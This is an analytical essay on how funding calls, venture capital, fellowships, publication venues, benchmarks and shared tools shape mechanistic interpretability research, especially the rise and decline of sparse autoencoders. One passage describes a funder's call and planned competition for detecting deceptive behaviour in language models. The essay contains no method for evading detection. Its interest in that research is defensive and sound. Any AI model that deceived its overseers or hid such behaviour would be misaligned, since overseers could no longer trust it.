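In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and its partners launched a fund for alignment research, worth £15 million according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the UK government announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. The grants average about £450,000 if the first round used the whole fund, as the UK AI Security Institute indicates. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*, a listing for applicants, includes interpretability as one of at least eleven priorities, alongside subjects such as learning theory and cognitive science. The fund's backers also include Anthropic and the foundation Schmidt Sciences, so it is less independent of AI companies and private foundations than it looks.

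### Calls that name a method and calls that name a problem

In 2021 Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, had Chris Olah write the interpretability part of a call for proposals. Olah (2021) expected the work would most likely resemble Circuits, though he was open to other ideas. He suggested finding more features and circuits, scaling the approach to larger models and resolving polysemanticity. By his count, researchers had reverse-engineered about 30% of InceptionV1's neurons, a far larger share than in any other modern network.

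Few people could have written a better-informed call for proposals than Olah. But he already led the best-known team in the area, and now his view of what was promising also guided funding for researchers outside that team. There is no record of whether researchers with other ideas stayed away as a result.

Four years later, the same funder tried to do the opposite. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million, for work in 21 areas, seven of them on model transparency. For research on finding the features a model represents, Open Philanthropy wanted to diversify "beyond sparse autoencoders, currently the most widely studied approach".

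A companion guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), credits sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with a significant breakthrough but lists several faults. It favors well-motivated departures from existing techniques over small improvements on the usual measures. Suggested projects included searching for features that are not directions and splitting up a model's weights instead of its activations. SAEs were still the point of reference, because applicants had to explain which limitation of dictionary learning they meant to tackle.

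The call appeared in February 2025, more than a month before Google DeepMind's team announced its move away from SAEs. This weakens Chris Potts's claim that opinion changed only when prominent insiders spoke, since at least one big funder had already decided that too few people were working on alternatives. But the funder had consulted technical advisers, some of whom may have been insiders.

Schmidt Sciences built its 2026 interpretability call around the problem of detecting deceptive behaviour in language models and steering models away from it. It offered $300,000 to $1 million per project, over one to three years. Tools had to outperform baselines that don't use a model's weights. New training objectives for SAEs were out of scope unless applicants tested their effect on monitoring or steering, which rules out much of what the field published in 2024. The foundation also welcomed negative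 results showing that ordinary fine-tuning consistently beats steering methods based on interpretability.

Schmidt Sciences plans a related competition in which "blue teams" look for deceptive behaviours without knowing in advance what they are. The task resembles the hidden-flaw test that would settle some of the argument over whether SAEs are good for exploration.

A funding call that specifies a problem lets researchers propose methods the funder has never heard of, but it favours methods that already work well enough to win funding. A new theory that needs five years of work before it can be used to detect anything would struggle to meet Schmidt's conditions, whereas a call for work on that theory could support it through those years. If a call specifies a method, though, applicants can relabel what they already do. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that by 2024 almost any work on a model's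 internals could pass as "mechanistic". These effects are inferred from the funders' rules, because neither funder has published a comparison of the proposals that different wordings attracted.

Evidence from medicine suggests that a call alone will not get many researchers to change direction. A 2020 study by Kyle Myers found that when the US National Institutes of Health offered money for work on particular topics, it took a substantial amount to get a scientist to change direction even slightly. If interpretability researchers are similar, a call for alternatives to SAEs will mainly help people who already have one.

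### Goodfire and the company teams

Venture capital now supplies more money than any single funding call above. Goodfire raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, bringing its total funding to $209 million, Torrence reported for Bloomberg. Not all of that money goes to research, because Goodfire also has to spend on products and customers.

When Goodfire announced a $50 million funding round in 2025, it presented its researchers as pioneers of SAEs. *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, its 2026 announcement of the next round, doesn't mention SAEs. The examples of success were halving a language model's hallucinations and finding a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease, and Goodfire also promised to continue basic research. Customers who want fewer hallucinations presumably don't mind which method is used, so a firm like this can support several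 at once. It probably has less room for a method with no foreseeable product.

OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. That is over four times Goodfire's February valuation. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). OpenAI did bring the company in as one of four outside assessors, which it announced on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Goodfire's researchers will monitor and debug training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's own staff, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

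A sale would have affected the variety of methods in the field because Goodfire employs leading researchers on neurons and on decomposing weights. Both approaches would have come to depend on the priorities of a single AI laboratory. Company teams can change direction together, as DeepMind's did in 2025, and their members then lose support for the old method all at once. University researchers change direction one group at a time, which is slower but leaves some groups working on the old method long enough to test whether it was right to drop it.

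### Fellowships and mentors

Many newcomers enter through short fellowships. The best known is MATS, an independent programme that places them with established researchers for 12 weeks in Berkeley, California. Selected fellows can then continue for 6 to 12 months in London. Anthropic and Goodfire also have their own fellowship programmes.

Fellows usually work on something close to their mentor's interests. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic fellows released open-source software for building attribution graphs, which their mentors' team had introduced two months earlier. This is a sensible way to train people, since mentors give the best advice on methods they know, but it also lets a popular mentor quickly draw many people to one method. Neel Nanda received $70,000 from Open Philanthropy for independent interpretability research and later became a mentor. Adrià Garriga-Alonso credits him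 with much of the excitement about SAEs.

The same pipeline also produced one of the most damaging studies of SAEs, the probing comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues. MATS lists Joshua Engels as its fellow on that study, and Nanda co-wrote it. Two years earlier, Hoagy Cunningham had listed MATS as an affiliation on one of the two papers that started the SAE wave. So fellowships spread whatever questions mentors currently have, including whether the mentors' own method works, and don't tie newcomers to one method.

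The timetable probably narrows the choice more. A fellow who has 12 weeks and needs results to win an extension has good reason to pick a method with working software and a known list of next steps. Improving an SAE or comparing SAEs with logistic regression fits that schedule, but inventing a replacement for SAEs doesn't. Nobody seems to have published figures on which methods fellows chose or how the choice affected their extensions, so this is a guess based on the incentives.

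### Four approaches outside the main wave

**Causal abstraction** starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm a network uses. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it starts by adding the first two. The researcher runs it on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 1, then repeats the first run with one group of activations copied from the second. If those activations hold the partial sum, the answer should change from 6 to 12, because 9 has replaced 3. The score is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer. Later versions use training to search for the right combination of neurons. The flexibility of this search is also the method's main weakness. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted search can match almost any network to almost any algorithm.

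Atticus Geiger, Potts and others at Stanford developed the approach from about 2020. Potts's group also helped produce AxBench, in which SAEs performed badly. A field that supports a rival method therefore gains critics who know the subject well and have no reason to protect the favourite.

**Parameter decomposition** splits up the network's weights. In one version, a program rewrites a weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

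$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Component $c$ detects the direction $v_c$ in its input and writes $u_c$ to its output. The components are trained to add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any single input, so that removing the rest leaves the answer nearly unchanged. They describe a computation, whereas an SAE describes one layer's state. The first experiments used only tiny networks, and their results depended heavily on the training settings. Lee Sharkey, a co-author of Cunningham's SAE paper, developed the idea with Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and others at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Sharkey, Bushnaq and Braun continued the work at Goodfire. Open Philanthropy cited their work when it invited proposals of this kind.

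**Singular learning theory** asks how complex a trained network really is, given that many settings of its weights behave identically. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of weight settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. For small $\varepsilon$, and leaving out a logarithmic factor,

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

A small $\lambda$ means a simple solution. Suppose the loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. The settings with loss below a tolerance $\varepsilon$ form a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda$ is 1. If the loss is just $w_1^2$, the second weight doesn't matter, the settings form a strip of width $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and $\lambda$ is ½. Making the tolerance 100 times stricter shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's width only by a factor of 10. Researchers estimate $\lambda$ during training and look for sudden changes, some of which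 happen as structures such as induction heads form. Because $\lambda$ is a single number, they can tell from it that something has changed but not what, so they also need other tools.

The Japanese statistician Sumio Watanabe had worked on this theory for more than two decades before AI safety researchers took an interest. Timaeus, a nonprofit founded in 2023, now applies it to language models together with mathematicians from Melbourne. In 2025 Open Philanthropy suggested a project on how real networks depart from the theory's idealised limits, but required theorists to check their claims against real networks.

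**Models built to be interpretable** don't need a separate explanation. In a concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described in 2020, the network first scores concepts that people have chosen, such as "beak" and "feathers", and then predicts the class from those scores alone. A user who sees that the beak score is wrong can correct it and watch the prediction change. But somebody has to label the concepts, and the scores can encode information about the picture beyond those concepts. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued for years that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, and that doing so loses little or no accuracy on many kinds of structured data.

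Funding is harder to get for work on language models. Open Philanthropy set a high bar for new transparent architectures because it thought the idea had attracted more interest than its tractability justified, and because its staff might be unable to tell good proposals from bad ones. Leo Gao's group could still pursue very sparse language models because OpenAI funded the work.

### How many funders, and for how long?

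A funder that lacks the expertise to judge an approach will reasonably avoid it, so unusual methods depend on having several funders who know different things. Suppose each of five funders has a 20% chance of supporting an unusual method. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one supports it is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%. If all five follow the same adviser, the chance stays at 20%.

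Interpretability's funders are not very independent of one another. Schmidt Sciences and Anthropic both back the UK's fund. Goodfire lists Eric Schmidt among its investors, and The Information describes it as Anthropic-backed. Open Philanthropy has also been a major supporter of MATS. These funders may still make different choices, but counting them as separate sources would overstate how varied the funding is.

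Many small grants may also achieve more than a few large ones. Jean-Michel Fortin and David Currie found in 2013 that Canadian scientists with bigger grants had only slightly more impact, and less impact per dollar, so they suggested spreading money more widely. Parts of interpretability may be an exception, since training dictionaries for a large model takes a lot of computing power.

Reviewers can narrow the field too. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues had 142 medical researchers each score 15 proposals, assigned at random from a pool of about 150. They reported in 2016 that reviewers gave lower scores to very novel proposals and to those close to their own expertise. Experts may see more faults in work they know, but Open Philanthropy admits the opposite bias, towards research areas its evaluators know.

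The time that researchers get varies even more than the money:

| Arrangement | Usual length |
| --- | --- |
| MATS fellowship | 12 weeks, sometimes with 6–12 months more |
| Open Philanthropy project grant, 2025 | 6 months to 2 years |
| Schmidt Sciences interpretability grant, 2026 | 1 to 3 years |
| DARPA contract, 2017 | 4 years |

The best evidence on grant length comes from a 2011 study by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, which compared life scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants. The institute supported people for at least five years, tolerated early failure and let them change projects, while the government grants had shorter review cycles and fixed plans. The institute's scientists published 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers that ended up among the 1% most cited.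 They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before. Some of the difference may come from the institute choosing better scientists rather than from its funding terms, although the researchers tried to correct for this.

If the result carries over to interpretability, long support would help most with methods like singular learning theory, which take years to work on models of practical interest. But a five-year grant for SAE research awarded in early 2024 would have kept its holder on SAEs until 2029. The institute avoided this problem by funding people rather than projects. An interpretability funder could test this approach by taking a group of equally promising applicants and randomly assigning half to receive five years of funding with the freedom to switch methods, and the rest to receive the usual two-year project grants.

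## Publication venues, benchmarks and shared tools

Interpretability researchers need a way to tell colleagues about results from unpopular methods, even when they have funding, and about faults in popular ones. They can publish at peer-reviewed workshops, on company websites or on forums where posts appear the same day. They also share benchmarks and trained dictionaries, which make some methods much easier to adopt than others.

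### Where researchers publish

The online journal Distill, which carried the first Circuits articles, tried to give interactive explanations the standing of ordinary papers. It kept every article on GitHub and ran peer review in the public issue tracker there (Distill, 2018). Its volunteer editors spent more than 50 hours improving some of the early articles. On 2 July 2021 the journal began a hiatus that its editors said might last indefinitely.

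Distill (2021) blamed its hiatus on burnout and conflicting roles. Editors coached authors and then had to accept or reject their articles. Editors also wrote a good share of the journal's articles, which critics took as a sign of favouritism. In response, the journal held back several articles by its editors, even though it considered them valuable.

Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and the two others who drafted the announcement expected researchers to publish most such work themselves. They thought authors got faster and more useful comments by asking colleagues directly, but acknowledged that journals can push groups at different institutions to engage with each other's criticism. Criticism from other institutions matters for herding because the colleagues an author chooses are more likely to share the author's assumptions.

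In December 2021, Anthropic's interpretability team began publishing the Transformer Circuits Thread on its own website. The team decides what appears there, though it has sometimes invited outsiders to comment.

| Venue | Who reviews | How fast | Reports of failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distill, until 2021 | Editors and outside reviewers | Slow by the end, like a typical journal | Criticism, in discussion articles |
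| Transformer Circuits Thread | Anthropic's team and people it asks | Short updates, roughly monthly in 2024 | Yes, in the updates |
| LessWrong and the Alignment Forum | Moderators at most; readers comment afterwards | Same day | Yes |
| BlackboxNLP | Volunteer reviewers | Once a year | If reviewers accept them |
| Mechanistic interpretability workshops at ICML and NeurIPS | Volunteer reviewers | Months after submission | If reviewers accept them |
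| Workshops on negative results | Volunteer reviewers | About once a year | Their main purpose |

Slow venues are less of a problem because researchers can post a preprint months before reviewers decide. The venues differ more in who sees the work than in speed. Many language researchers didn't know the forums existed, and one forum commenter complained that people there mostly ignored older explainable AI research on the same problems.

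On LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, readers vote on posts and everyone can see the totals. In the cascade model, a vote is like a choice that newcomers can see without knowing the reasons for it, while a comment reveals some of the commenter's evidence. A forum can therefore quickly spread both a fashion and the objections to it.

The informal updates are probably the field's best outlet for reporting failures. Anthropic asked readers to treat its updates like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Google DeepMind copied the format in 2024 for work that didn't meet its standard for a paper, including replications and negative results. In one case, its team tried to train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on compressed versions of models made with Tracr, a tool that turns a known program into a transformer. Because the program is known, researchers could have checked the SAEs against the right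 answer, but compressing the models proved too difficult. Few journals would publish that result, but it could save another group weeks of work.

The team published its negative result on harmful prompts the same way in March 2025, in a list of "snippets". Smith and colleagues didn't think the material suited a paper. They also included smaller findings, such as that SAEs trained from scratch on chat data did about as well as existing SAEs given a little extra training. The post wasn't peer reviewed, but critics responded within the month, and it influenced the field more than most papers do.

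DeepMind's researchers already had good reputations, so they could, with little risk to their careers, publish work that wouldn't count as a paper. A student whose month-long experiment fails has less reason to write it up. Authors get less credit for a failure than for a new method. Lack of a venue is probably not the main obstacle, because workshops for negative results have existed since 2020, including Insights from Negative Results in NLP and I Can't Believe It's Not Better.

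### How three benchmarks score methods

A benchmark gives everyone the same task and scoring, so an unknown group can show that its method works. AxBench, on which SAEs did badly, tests both detection and steering. For steering, Wu and colleagues gave the model ten instructions per concept, used half to choose the steering strength and scored the answers to the other half. Each score is the harmonic mean of ratings for concept, relevance and fluency. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give zero, so a method can't make up for gibberish by mentioning the concept often. Anyone can add a list of concepts or a new method to the benchmark.

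Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, compared only SAEs with one another. They trained more than 200 of them, using seven designs, and scored them in eight ways that take one to two hours per SAE. Besides reconstruction, readable latents and probing, the tests cover the following:

- **Absorption** occurs when a general latent stops responding to some of its cases because more specific latents have taken them over. A latent for words starting with S might respond to 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%.
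- **Spurious correlation removal** starts with a probe that has learned to use gender to predict people's professions. The test switches off the latents most related to gender and measures how much the probe's predictions of profession improve.
- **Targeted probe perturbation** switches off the latents for one class, such as nurses, and checks that the probe for nurses gets worse while the probes for other professions don't.
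- **Unlearning** measures whether suppressing some latents removes the model's knowledge of dangerous biology without harming its other knowledge.
- **RAVEL** is the fact-editing test that Korznikov's group also used.

The third benchmark, from Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, has one track for methods that find circuits. An entrant names the parts of a model that matter for a task, and the test replaces the activations of all the other parts with ones from an altered prompt. Let $m$ be how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the one that fits the altered prompt. The circuit's faithfulness is

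$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $N$ is the whole model, $C$ is the circuit and $\varnothing$ is the model with every part replaced. If $m$ is 3 for the whole model, −1 with everything replaced and 2 for the circuit, then $f$ is 0.75.

A large circuit can easily be faithful, so Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness, $f$, at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. They compute two scores from the resulting curve. The area under the curve is higher for circuits that do the task well. The area between the curve and 1 is lower for circuits that behave like the whole model, including its mistakes, and zero is perfect. On this second score, random circuits get about 0.7 and the best methods get less than 0.1 on most tasks.

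The other track uses the swaps from causal abstraction. Suppose an entrant thinks that certain activations record whether a sum requires carrying a one. The test runs the model on 17 + 25 but replaces those activations with the ones from 30 + 47, which needs no carrying. If the entrant is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. SAE latents did no better here than the plain dimensions of the model's activations.

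Mueller and colleagues describe a benchmark as a claim about what should matter to a field. Their second track is an example. Atticus Geiger, who co-led the project, had helped develop causal abstraction, and his group invented the best method in the paper, which trains directly on this kind of score. The result is still informative, but the ranking isn't neutral. Similarly, a benchmark that compares only SAEs can help researchers choose among them, but a good score on it is no reason to prefer SAEs to another method. Karvonen and colleagues themselves report that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of their tasks.

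Mueller and colleagues keep some of their benchmark's test data private so that entrants can't tune their methods to it. Few people have entered, however. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop competition based on the benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, and one team entered two methods in the other track. Several of the improvements came from averaging the scores of existing methods or discarding connections whose effects were inconsistent.

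### Exploration or measurement?

Some leading researchers think that interpretability is too young for fixed metrics. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, a March 2024 Anthropic note, Olah and Jermyn point out that a single number can hide most of what is happening in the data. They cite Anscombe's quartet, four sets of points that have nearly the same averages, spreads and correlation but look completely different when plotted. Researchers in a mature field know which hypotheses to test and what each number means, but in a young field the right hypothesis may still be unknown. For example, a nineteenth-century physicist comparing explanations of the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear physics, however careful the experiments.

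Olah and Jermyn are especially critical of papers that define a metric and measure it rigorously but never establish that it tracks the property of interest. They admit to making a similar mistake when a change to their own dictionary training looked promising on summary statistics. They realised that the statistics had misled them only when they looked at the latents.

"Reflections on Qualitative Research" suggests looking for a "signal of structure", a pattern so detailed that it can't be noise or an artefact of the instrument. Its model is Robert Hooke's drawings of cells. Nobody needed error bars to see that Hooke had found something, even if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens first. It also cites the weights between curve detectors as an example.

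The requirement that the pattern come from nowhere else is hard to meet. Olah and Jermyn acknowledge that some saliency maps fail it because their structure comes from the photograph. Readable SAE latents can fail it too. Heap and colleagues found such latents in networks with random weights, so some of the structure may come from the text. Looking only at latents from a trained model would not have revealed this. The car circuit is another warning, because two experienced researchers studied it closely and, according to one of them, misread it.

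Chris Potts, who helped create AxBench, sympathises with the case for exploration, but he argues that without benchmarks, popular groups get attention whatever they do, while everyone else has to keep justifying their assumptions. If an unusual idea does well on a benchmark, people will probably pay attention to it. Potts began his career in linguistics, where Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program is still considered exploratory after more than 30 years. He also thinks the choice between exploration and benchmarks is partly false, because his group built AxBench in a few months on very little money, and Anthropic could easily afford to make a new version every week.

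The history of AxBench supports Potts. A university group with a rival method made the comparison, and DeepMind's team later cited it when giving SAEs a lower priority. An essay making the same criticism would probably have had less effect, and Potts's public warning in August 2024 doesn't seem to have changed much.

The history of reconstruction error supports Olah and Jermyn. In April 2024, a month after their note, their colleagues at Anthropic wrote that they were generally excited by any change that consistently cut the training loss by at least 1%, though they acknowledged that the loss wasn't their real goal. An SAE of unlimited size could reconstruct every possible activation vector perfectly, with only one latent active at a time, by giving each vector its own latent, but nobody would learn anything from it. In practice, Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs, which learn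 several nested dictionaries at once, were much better than other designs at separating concepts but reconstructed activations slightly worse, so anyone choosing by reconstruction error would have rejected them.

New benchmarks can also be bad proxies, so adding more doesn't automatically solve the problem. Chanin (2026) audited six of the SAEBench tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* As one check, Chanin scored the same sparse autoencoder (SAE) five times with different random seeds. With five runs, two single scores have to differ by about 3.9 standard deviations for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. In the targeted probe perturbation test with 50 latents switched off, the average score was 0.094 and the required difference was 0.083, so an SAE that scored 0.17 would not be reliably better than one that scored 0.09.

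Scores on that test and on spurious correlation removal also fell as training went on when 500 latents were switched off, as if training made SAEs worse. Chanin recommends dropping both tests. When Chanin compared four variants of one design, only seven of 34 metrics could be used to distinguish them with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. This helps explain why researchers kept optimising reconstruction error. It gives clear, repeatable results, though it measures something somewhat different from what they want to know.

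The audit is also a good example of a benchmark improving. Chanin had co-written "SAEBench", and the most reliable of the audited tests uses 113 datasets that Kantamneni's group assembled to test whether SAEs were useful at all. But the audit came 14 months after the benchmark, and in the meantime people may have chosen designs based on noise.

### Gemma Scope and the price of entry

Benchmarks affect which methods look good, and shared tools make some of them practical for more people to try. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Gemma Scope* that the cost of training a full set of SAEs had limited research outside industry, so they released SAEs for every layer of two Gemma 2 models and some layers of a third, along with a tutorial. Neuronpedia, a website announced in March 2024, let people browse SAE latents without writing code. Open libraries such as dictionary_learning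 made it easier to train an SAE.

Potts has estimated what it would cost to reproduce Gemma Scope. DeepMind's team reported using more than 20% of the computation that went into training GPT-3, which was about $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. Potts assumes a chip that can do $2 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second and runs at half that speed in practice:

$$\frac{0.2 \times 3.14 \times 10^{23}}{0.5 \times 2 \times 10^{14}} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds} \approx 175{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

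At $1.20 to $2.00 per chip-hour, that comes to between $210,000 and $350,000.

The true cost would probably be higher. Potts assumed a faster number format than he believes DeepMind used, and he left out the cost of running Gemma to produce the activations and of storing them. DeepMind stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. That would cost about $450,000 a month at a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte per month, although a team could avoid much of this by recomputing activations as needed. Salaries and failed runs would add to the total.

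Even the lower figure would use up most of a $300,000 grant, the smallest that Schmidt Sciences offered in 2026. A student in late 2024 could start on SAEs for almost nothing, while a student who preferred a method that needed its own large set of trained components would have had to find a sponsor first. This gives people a reason to choose SAEs whether or not they are better. It differs from a cascade because the student needn't believe that earlier researchers knew anything.

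How disadvantaged a rival method is depends on what it needs. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs in about 12 hours on one graphics processor, which would cost roughly $25 at $2 an hour. A new kind of dictionary is cheap to test on one layer and becomes expensive only when its inventors want others to use it everywhere. Difference in means doesn't require anyone to release trained dictionaries, and neurons come with the model, so the return to neurons in 2026 didn't depend on anyone paying for a new collection.

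Gemma Scope also made it easier to criticize SAEs. AxBench, both main probing studies and Chanin's audit used its SAEs, and Smith and colleagues pointed out that anyone could type a sentence into Neuronpedia and see that many of the active latents had no clear explanation.

In 2025, the year DeepMind's team gave SAE research a lower priority, Google released a second collection, Gemma Scope 2, for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), it contains transcoders as well as SAEs. Such a release can keep a method in use after its sponsor loses interest, which is useful if the sponsor was wrong to lose interest. A funder who wanted more variety could pay for similar collections for one or two rival methods, and a foundation could afford this at Potts's prices.

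### Proposed reforms

Korznikov and colleagues want everyone who proposes a new SAE to compare it with three versions that have partly random components. Researchers would train the random versions with the same settings, score them on the same metrics, repeat the comparison with several seeds and report the gap for each metric. For one SAE, this adds about 36 hours on one processor. Doing it for all of Gemma Scope would add perhaps $630,000 to $1,050,000 to Potts's estimate, so large projects would have to test only a few layers. This is the easiest reform to justify, because it takes little compute for a single SAE and would have shown much earlier that several popular metrics are weak. But beating the random versions doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features.

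Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, want researchers to report whether repeated training runs find the same features. Their measure pairs each latent in one SAE with a latent in another and averages the cosine similarity of the pairs. TopK SAEs trained on a language model scored about 0.80. A score that high is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's finding that most features change with the seed. If 40% of the pairs matched perfectly and the other 60% had a similarity of about 0.67, the average would be 0.80.

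Song and colleagues support their case with a theorem about when a sparse dictionary is unique. The theorem assumes perfect reconstruction and uses 940,800 examples for a dictionary of 16 latents with three active at a time. For 65,536 latents with 50 active, the number of examples has more than 350 digits. The theorem therefore can't guarantee consistency in any SAE of practical size.

It is still worth reporting how consistent latents are across runs, because a latent that appears in only one run is a poor basis for a claim about the model. But consistency would be easy to game as a target. Someone who started every run with the same random directions and never changed them would get a perfect score without learning anything about the model, so researchers should report consistency alongside the random baselines.

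Tests based on a problem would do more to help rival methods. Smith and colleagues looked for a task they could describe without mentioning interpretability, and anyone with a probe, a prompt or a new theory can enter a test of that kind. The winner may be a method that provides no understanding, which is the main objection of people who want to explain networks fully. Tests that require entrants to find a hidden flaw, like the competition Schmidt Sciences plans, would answer part of that objection. Organisers should also replace the tasks regularly, before people design methods around them.

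Giving researchers credit for replication may be the hardest reform. When DeepMind's team found that one of Anthropic's training tricks did worse than the older remedy, it published the result as a snippet, which would do little for someone applying for an academic job. Distill found that reviewers worked far harder on its discussion articles, where the community treated their criticism as a scientific contribution. A workshop could offer the same incentive by inviting a signed replication of each method that many people have started using, and publishing it whether or not the method holds up. For neurons, the labelling study that inneratom-ai plan would be an obvious first choice.
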